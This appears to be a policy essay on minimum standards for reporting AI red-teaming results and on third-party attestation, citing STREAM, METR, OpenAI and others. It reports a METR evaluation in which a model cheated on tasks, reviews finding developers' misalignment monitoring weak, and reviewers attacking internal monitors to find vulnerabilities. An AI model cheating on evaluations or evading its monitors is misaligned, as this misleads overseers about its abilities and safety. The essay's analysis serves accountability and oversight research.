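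A report should also identify the attacker that the testers were imitating. STREAM requires reports to state the type of actor, and its sample answer describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that describing such actors more precisely would make comparisons between systems more meaningful. It would also identify the person being helped, which any claim about uplift needs to specify.

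Feffer and colleagues ask what instructions the testers received, and there is now good evidence that this belongs on the list. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports experiments in which the area of risk named in the instructions affected the harms found about as much as the choice of model did. Testers may find few biological harms because their instructions barely mentioned biology. Without the instructions, outsiders can't compare a success rate with anyone else's. The paper calls such a rate "uninterpretable", which goes slightly too far, because a developer that gives two models the same unpublished instructions still learns which one did better.

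The proposals differ most over how to report success. Feffer and colleagues want the developer to set criteria, a point of comparison and an acceptable level of risk before the exercise begins. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation and science department (ISED), asks for the scoring method in detail, including the version and prompt of any language model used as a judge and the instructions given to any human judges.

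ISED also wants confidence intervals in almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. A developer should give an interval for results from a fixed set of prompts. If an expert searched manually instead, the developer should explain why there is no interval.

STREAM calls for reports to give the highest score as well as the average, because one dangerous answer can matter more than many harmless ones. It also calls for them to state how often human graders agreed, or whether anyone checked an automated grader against people. The international network's guidance recommends a similar check on a representative sample. That guidance excludes red teaming, but the check would catch many of the judging errors that distort attack success rates.

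OpenAI suggests another measure, the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost is:

cost per success = c / p

The cost of a successful attack depends on the cost per attempt as well as the success rate. With a 1% success rate, attempts at $2 each come to about $200 per success, which almost any attacker could afford. At $5,000 each, they come to about $500,000.

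Finally, OpenAI wants evaluators to explain how they checked that a result was genuine, for instance by counting the tasks a model refused. It cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated how long a task the model could complete, measured in human working time. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about six after reviewers discounted tasks on which the model had cheated.

None of these proposals includes a severity scale for grading findings. The Frontier Model Forum comes closest, with an overall risk level such as "medium" or "high" for the model rather than for each finding.

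### STREAM's 40% bypass rate

STREAM does contain one red-team success rate, in the sample text for its criterion on falsification. This criterion asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they committed to that before testing. In the sample, an invented developer tells the UK and US government institutes in advance that it will raise its model's risk level to "Elevated Concern" if at least three of these five conditions hold:

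- The model beats the average human expert on two or more chemical or biological benchmarks.
- It raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red teamers bypass its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal testing finds a "major" increase in threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger safeguards.

The 40% warning level is an illustration, not a recommended limit, and it would need more detail before anyone could use it, since the sample text doesn't define a bypass. In the earlier example of 500 attempts at 50 requests, the bypass rate is 5% if the developer counts attempts and 40% if it counts requests, so only the second method reaches the warning level.

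The three-of-five rule is also lenient. If red teamers got past the safeguards every time and novices improved by 90 points, the model would still meet only two conditions. A developer could fix this by letting an extreme result on one condition raise the risk level by itself.

Even so, the developer in the sample commits to a number before it knows the result, so it can't decide afterwards that 45% was acceptable. Hardly any red-team summaries include such a commitment. "No meaningful uplift" would be a much stronger claim if the developer had defined "meaningful" in advance.

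### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require some risk reporting. For example, all three call for reports on the risks of a developer's internal use of its own models, with a description of the safeguards and the remaining risk, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a compliance guide from the think tank IAPS.

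None of the three appears to require a developer to publish how many people red-teamed a model, how long they worked or how often they succeeded. The EU code comes closest, because an appendix requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the international network's guidance notes. A developer would struggle to show that a red-team exercise was reproducible without having recorded the testers' instructions, time and rule for success. But the standard applies to the evaluation itself, so a developer could meet it without putting those details in a public card.

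In *No Safety Without Standards* (March 2024), Lee argued that developers should have to submit red-team results to a central body, with detailed logs of what they did about the harms found. Lee also wanted explicit criteria for a successful exercise, but didn't specify what figures the results should include.

### What the proposals share

The table compares the six proposals that are specific enough to check item by item. "Partly" means a proposal includes a similar item, or includes the item only in some circumstances. STREAM's entries are based on its criteria for benchmark reports.

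| Item | Feffer and colleagues | Staufer and colleagues (Audit Cards) | Frontier Model Forum | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | OpenAI | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and attacker in question | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Model version and safeguards | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Number of testers | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Testers' expertise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
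| Time spent | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power, attempts or money | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rule for success | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Result | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statistical uncertainty | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Severity of each finding | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Most of the proposals ask, at least in part, for the harm and type of attacker considered, the model version and safeguards tested, the testers' expertise, the time or other resources they used, the criterion for success, and the result. These items are a reasonable core for a minimum disclosure.

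The number of testers is not part of this core, although it is probably the easiest figure to supply. Only Feffer and colleagues explicitly ask for it. STREAM asks for the number of people in a human comparison group, not the number of testers. The omission may be an oversight, since anyone asking for testers' expertise and hours might assume a headcount would be included. A minimum for red teaming should explicitly include the number of testers, because 300 hours of testing by two people is a different search from the same hours spread across 30.

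The core omits severity, which is a more serious gap. A developer could supply every item in the core without revealing whether its testers had elicited an insult or a usable step towards a weapon.

### The invented sentence, rewritten

The invented sentence at the beginning read, "External experts red-teamed the model for biological risks and found no meaningful uplift over existing tools." A developer could replace it with the following, which gives the shared items and the number of testers. Its figures are also invented.

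> Twelve outside biologists each spent 24 hours testing a version of the final model without refusal training or filters. All had doctorates, and five had worked with dangerous pathogens. We asked them to act as someone with an undergraduate degree in biology who wants to make a known biological weapon, and to ask it for help with the same ten steps. Two other biologists graded the 120 results. They counted a result as real help if the model gave correct information that such a person could not have found in an hour with a search engine. Six results met this standard.

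This version takes about 100 words and gives most of the information missing from the original. Readers now know how many experts took part, whether they had relevant experience, how long they worked and whether safeguards were on. They also know how many tasks the experts tried, how often the model helped, who judged whether it had, and that "existing tools" meant a search engine. It would not help an attacker much, because it names neither the pathogen nor the steps.

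Three questions remain. Readers don't know whether the graders agreed, how dangerous the worst result was, or what the developer would have called "meaningful". A few more sentences can deal with these:

> The graders disagreed about nine results, and a third biologist decided those. Five of the six helpful results saved time on a step that textbooks explain. The sixth solved a problem that would stop most beginners. We had decided before testing that three results like the sixth, or one that completed a critical step, would count as meaningful uplift.

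The developer can now write "no meaningful uplift" and readers can decide whether they agree. Some may think one solved problem is already too many. Readers can also calculate that, under the constant-rate model used earlier, one serious result in 288 hours doesn't rule out an average of one every 61 hours.

The longer version is still not an uplift study. The graders estimated what a beginner could find with a search engine, but no beginner actually tried. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should measure uplift directly as standard practice. A minimum disclosure can't replace that measurement, but it at least lets readers see that the finding is an expert opinion.

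### Padded hours and diluted success rates

Requiring developers to publish their testing hours gives them a reason to add cheap hours. Suppose the 12 biologists had found nothing in their 288 hours. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate would be one success every 96 hours. If the developer also hired 100 online workers with no biology training for ten hours each, the total would rise to 1,288 hours and the bound would fall to one every 429 hours, though the search for biological dangers would have barely changed.

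The best reply is to require developers to report hours for each type of tester and each type of harm, so that readers can exclude the online workers' hours. Developers should also count only people who did some work, as Anthropic did in its 2025 bounty programme. McCaslin and colleagues faced the same problem with STREAM and replaced vague questions with concrete ones. For instance, they preferred to ask about the question-writers' experience rather than how the developer built the test.

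A developer could still pay real experts to do very little, but padding the hours this way costs money, while writing "extensive testing" is free.

Success rates are easy to manipulate. If 20 of 200 serious attacks work, the rate is 10%, but the developer can lower it to 1% by adding 1,800 outdated prompts that never work. OpenAI's cost measure has the same weakness. At $1 an attempt, the added prompts raise the apparent cost of a success from $10 to $100, although a sensible attacker would skip them and still pay $10.

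Developers could also lower the rate by changing the testers' instructions. When an exercise turns up little harm, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* recommends rewriting the instructions as a way to find more with almost no extra effort. Developers could just as easily rewrite them to find less, for example by steering testers towards subjects that the model handles well.

To prevent dilution, a report should give the numerator and denominator separately for each attack method, along with the result for the strongest one. In this example, readers would see 20 of 200 for one method and 0 of 1,800 for the other, and would know which method to worry about. If naming the methods would reveal too much, the developer can label them A and B. The report should also include the testers' instructions, at least in summary.

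### Small developers and the limits of a checklist

Reporting minimum figures could be a burden for a company with ten employees. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking developers only to describe work they had already done. They wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. The number of testers, the dates and the model version take almost no effort to report.

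Grading takes more work. If two biologists each spend 15 minutes on each of the 120 results in the rewritten example, they will spend 60 hours in total, about a fifth of the time spent on testing. A small developer could ask the second grader to check only a sample and report its size. It could also report that two people tested the model for an afternoon and that nobody graded the results. That would look bad, but it would be accurate, and readers would know not to rely on the test.

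ISED suggests that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk. This is better than exempting companies for being small, because a small company can release a dangerous model. If it publishes the weights, it can't recall them, so readers need the evidence before release.

The hardest objection is that developers and readers will treat a completed checklist as proof of safety. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could meet STREAM in full even if the tests it describes were "highly flawed", and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM's scoring adds to the risk because each criterion is worth up to one point, so a report can lose as much for omitting a forecast about future models as for failing to say which safeguards were on. ISED also warns that rigid formats can encourage gaming.

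Checklists are particularly unsuited to exploratory red teaming. If OpenAI had felt obliged to give a success rate for the discovery that GPT-4o could imitate users' voices, it might have produced a meaningless percentage or assigned its testers to something easier to count.

A minimum standard should therefore let developers omit a figure if they explain why. Feffer and colleagues already ask for a justification when a developer withholds details, and STREAM accepts an explanation in place of a human comparison group. In the GPT-4o case, the developer could write that the testers had no fixed task and so no meaningful success rate, then report how many testers took part, how many hours they worked, and what they found. Some developers will give a stock excuse, but readers can challenge a stated reason more easily than an unexplained omission.

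The minimum should also include the judgement behind the figures. STREAM requires developers to explain which evidence mattered most and to report notable disagreements about what it meant. Reporting only a panel's average would have hidden the disagreement among Anthropic's three chemists about Claude Mythos 5.1.

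## Giving the figures to outside reviewers instead of the public

A developer that considers a figure too dangerous to publish can show it to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator. In what is called third-party attestation, that body then states publicly what it saw and concluded. Readers still don't see the figure, but they no longer have only the developer's word that it supports the conclusion.

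### STREAM's rule

McCaslin and colleagues built this option into STREAM. A developer may leave out details that could threaten national security, reveal proprietary methods, or be unsuitable for publication for some other reason. STREAM's examples of hazardous details include how to acquire a biological weapon and little-known facts about a specific pathogen. To avoid losing points for the omission, the developer must give the omitted details to an independent party, such as an AI security institute. Its model report must also confirm that it shared this specific information and include a statement about it from the independent party.

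A general assurance that the developer "works closely with government partners" would not qualify, because the confirmation has to cover the specific details withheld. STREAM also grades a single document, so a statement only on the reviewer's website would not count.

A developer can often redact part of an item instead of withholding all of it. In one of STREAM's sample answers, a fictional developer blacks out a pathogen and a genetic modification but states roughly how many words are missing and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test. A developer could redact a red-team transcript the same way.

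The rule has two weaknesses. A developer may use it whenever it reasonably believes that disclosure would be against the public interest, so it could send the number of testers to an institute instead of publishing it, even though attackers have no use for that number. The attestation also only has to be "relevant" to the withheld information, so an institute could arguably comply by writing "we received the developer's results" without telling readers anything about them.

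### What an attestation has to state

An attestation is worth more than the developer's own summary only if the reviewer would have objected to bad evidence. Suppose a reader thinks the withheld evidence is as likely to support the developer's conclusion as not. Let a be the chance that the reviewer endorses the conclusion if the evidence supports it, and b the chance if it doesn't. After an endorsement, the probability that the evidence supports the conclusion is:

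P = a / (a + b)

A developer always endorses its own conclusion, sound or not, so a and b are both 1 and P stays at 50%. A careful reviewer who endorses 95% of sound conclusions and 10% of unsound ones raises P to 90%. A hurried reviewer who endorses 95% of sound conclusions and 60% of unsound ones raises it only to 61%. If the developer can commission three careful reviews and publish just one favourable one, an unsound conclusion has a 27% chance of getting at least one endorsement, assuming the reviewers decide independently, and P falls from 90% to 79%.

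Readers can't observe b, but they can form an idea of it if they know what the reviewer saw, what the developer refused to show, how long the reviewer had, who paid, and who could edit or block the text. Take the invented exercise in which 12 biologists produced 120 results, and suppose the developer withholds the transcripts and the grade for each result. A useful attestation might read:

> Two of our biologists spent 40 hours on the developer's records of this exercise. They read all 120 results, regraded 40 chosen at random, and disagreed with the developer's grades on three. The developer did not pay us, and it refused to let us test the model ourselves. It could remove the names of pathogens and laboratory steps from this statement, but could not otherwise change or block it. We agree that the exercise did not show meaningful uplift, but we consider the worst result more dangerous than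 the developer does.

Forty hours allowed 20 minutes per result, which is enough to read each one carefully. The reviewers disagreed with the developer's grading on 7.5% of the sample. The developer's own graders had disagreed with each other equally often, so the grading was probably not unusually lenient. The refusal matters because reviewers who only read records can't find out how the model would have answered a better question.

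METR has published several statements with some of this information. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that were missing from the public version, got answers to more than two dozen questions, and assessed the redactions against four criteria. It also listed its public and non-public evidence separately. METR's redaction statement is much shorter in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In one sentence, METR states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions.

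### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February. Much of the argument relies on graded phrases, such as calling one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and the harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

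Three METR staff reviewed that section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

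Summarizing this review as "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate but very misleading. If the models' limits are the main reason for reassurance, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

The reviewers disclosed that they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". They also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Since the published review is so critical, Anthropic evidently didn't use its veto to suppress bad news in this case. But readers never see vetoed reviews, so they can't tell from published reviews alone how often developers veto them.

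The review was about misalignment, not red teaming for misuse, so some of its lessons apply here better than others. A reviewer of red-team results can likewise accept a conclusion while finding the evidence for it poor, so an attestation should judge the two separately. The withheld examples made informed reviewers more worried, which gives readers reason to doubt that a developer withholds only details that would leave their opinion unchanged.

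The main reason for agreement doesn't apply well to the risk of biological weapons. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help people make known biological weapons, so it can't rely on limited capability and has to show that its safeguards work. But red-team results should be easier to attest to than an absence of hidden misalignment, because a reviewer can count attempts, regrade a sample of answers, and repeat some of the attacks.

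An attestation also covers only what the reviewer examined. Anthropic disclosed in the same report's section on chemical and biological weapons that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. The Next Web considered this the most serious thing in the report. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a different section, so someone who heard only that METR had "reviewed Anthropic's risk report" could wrongly assume that METR had assessed this failure.

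### More access, more redaction

METR had much better access for two publications on 5 November, both about the use of AI to speed up AI research. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

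The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gave readers little of that evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

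| Statement | What the outsiders used | Developer's power over the text | What was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto or redact any part | Nothing redacted |
| METR on AI research, November | Private report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |
| Irregular on GPT-6 Astra | Its own tests | Not stated | Technical details of unpatched flaws |

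The METR rows show that when a reviewer has more direct access to the evidence, more of what it learns is confidential, so readers have to take more of its reasoning on trust.

### Irregular's statement on GPT-6 Astra

Outside testers' statements often reach the public through a system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes results from Irregular, which also published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Both contain figures, including the 86 of 226 challenges that Astra solved.

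Irregular's account groups the challenges by predicted difficulty. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions evidently didn't match how hard the challenges were for these models. A reader who had only the company's headline, "a sharp increase in cyber capability", could not have noticed this. Astra scored 52% and Sol 51% on a separate set of tasks on evading detection, so the increase wasn't universal.

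Irregular withheld technical details of newly discovered flaws because some may still be present in products people use. It still published success rates and disclosed that one browser exploit worked with a protective sandbox switched off. Developers could likewise withhold hazardous details from their red-teaming reports and publish the harmless figures.

Irregular doesn't state how many hours it worked, who paid, or whether OpenAI could edit the text. It praises OpenAI's "commitment to testing and security", and readers could judge that praise better if they knew these terms. Its statement is also not an attestation in STREAM's sense, because Irregular reported on its own tests and did not vouch for evidence that OpenAI had withheld. The UK AI Security Institute came closer when it tried to verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that the attempt had failed, and any attestation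 should include limits of this kind.

### Few reviewers, with access that developers can withdraw

Few organisations can do this work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, puts METR's staff at about 35 and argues that only a fraction evaluate models. METR's *Updates* page lists four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between March and November 2026, along with work on other companies. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can hire more staff, but reviewers of biological red teaming need rare expertise and permission to see dangerous material.

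Reviews can also arrive late. Jurkovic and colleagues published theirs 67 days after Anthropic's report, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. A developer could print an attestation in a system card only if it gave the reviewer enough time before release, when schedules are tightest.

Gyges raises a more basic objection, that METR isn't independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens for their models, which can be worth a lot of money. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges was answering a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

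Gyges is right that METR can't make Anthropic do anything, but a reviewer without that power can still give a useful attestation if it is willing to disagree in public. METR has done so. In May, a review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR also published an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, and explained how the two reviews differed. This makes it hard to believe that METR simply approves whatever Anthropic writes. It doesn't show that METR, or a newer evaluator with less money, would be as frank if it expected to lose access.

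Reviewers who can run their own tests depend less on the developer's account. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one person from METR and another from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, also for three weeks. These reviewers still needed the companies' permission, but they could discover problems that the companies had not written down.

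### Summaries of summaries

In the October review, METR's staff summarised a report in which Anthropic had summarised its own tests. Each summary can leave out important details, and a journalist or official may then reduce the review to a single sentence. A reviewer's statement that "the withheld results support the developer's conclusion" is also an unquantified summary, although the reviewer has less reason than the developer to be lenient.

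Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. Outsiders will usually have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and developers will gain less from choosing a friendly one. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR published its methods for that investigation but not its prompts or code.

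According to METR, much of the redacted evidence in the November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have read the evidence differently, and nobody outside the two organisations can check it.

Attestation works better for facts than for judgements. Two reviewers who count the same 500 attempts should get the same total, but they may disagree about whether the successes amount to meaningful uplift. When an exact figure is hazardous to publish, a reviewer can give a limit instead, such as that fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded for each type of weapon, without revealing which type had the highest rate.
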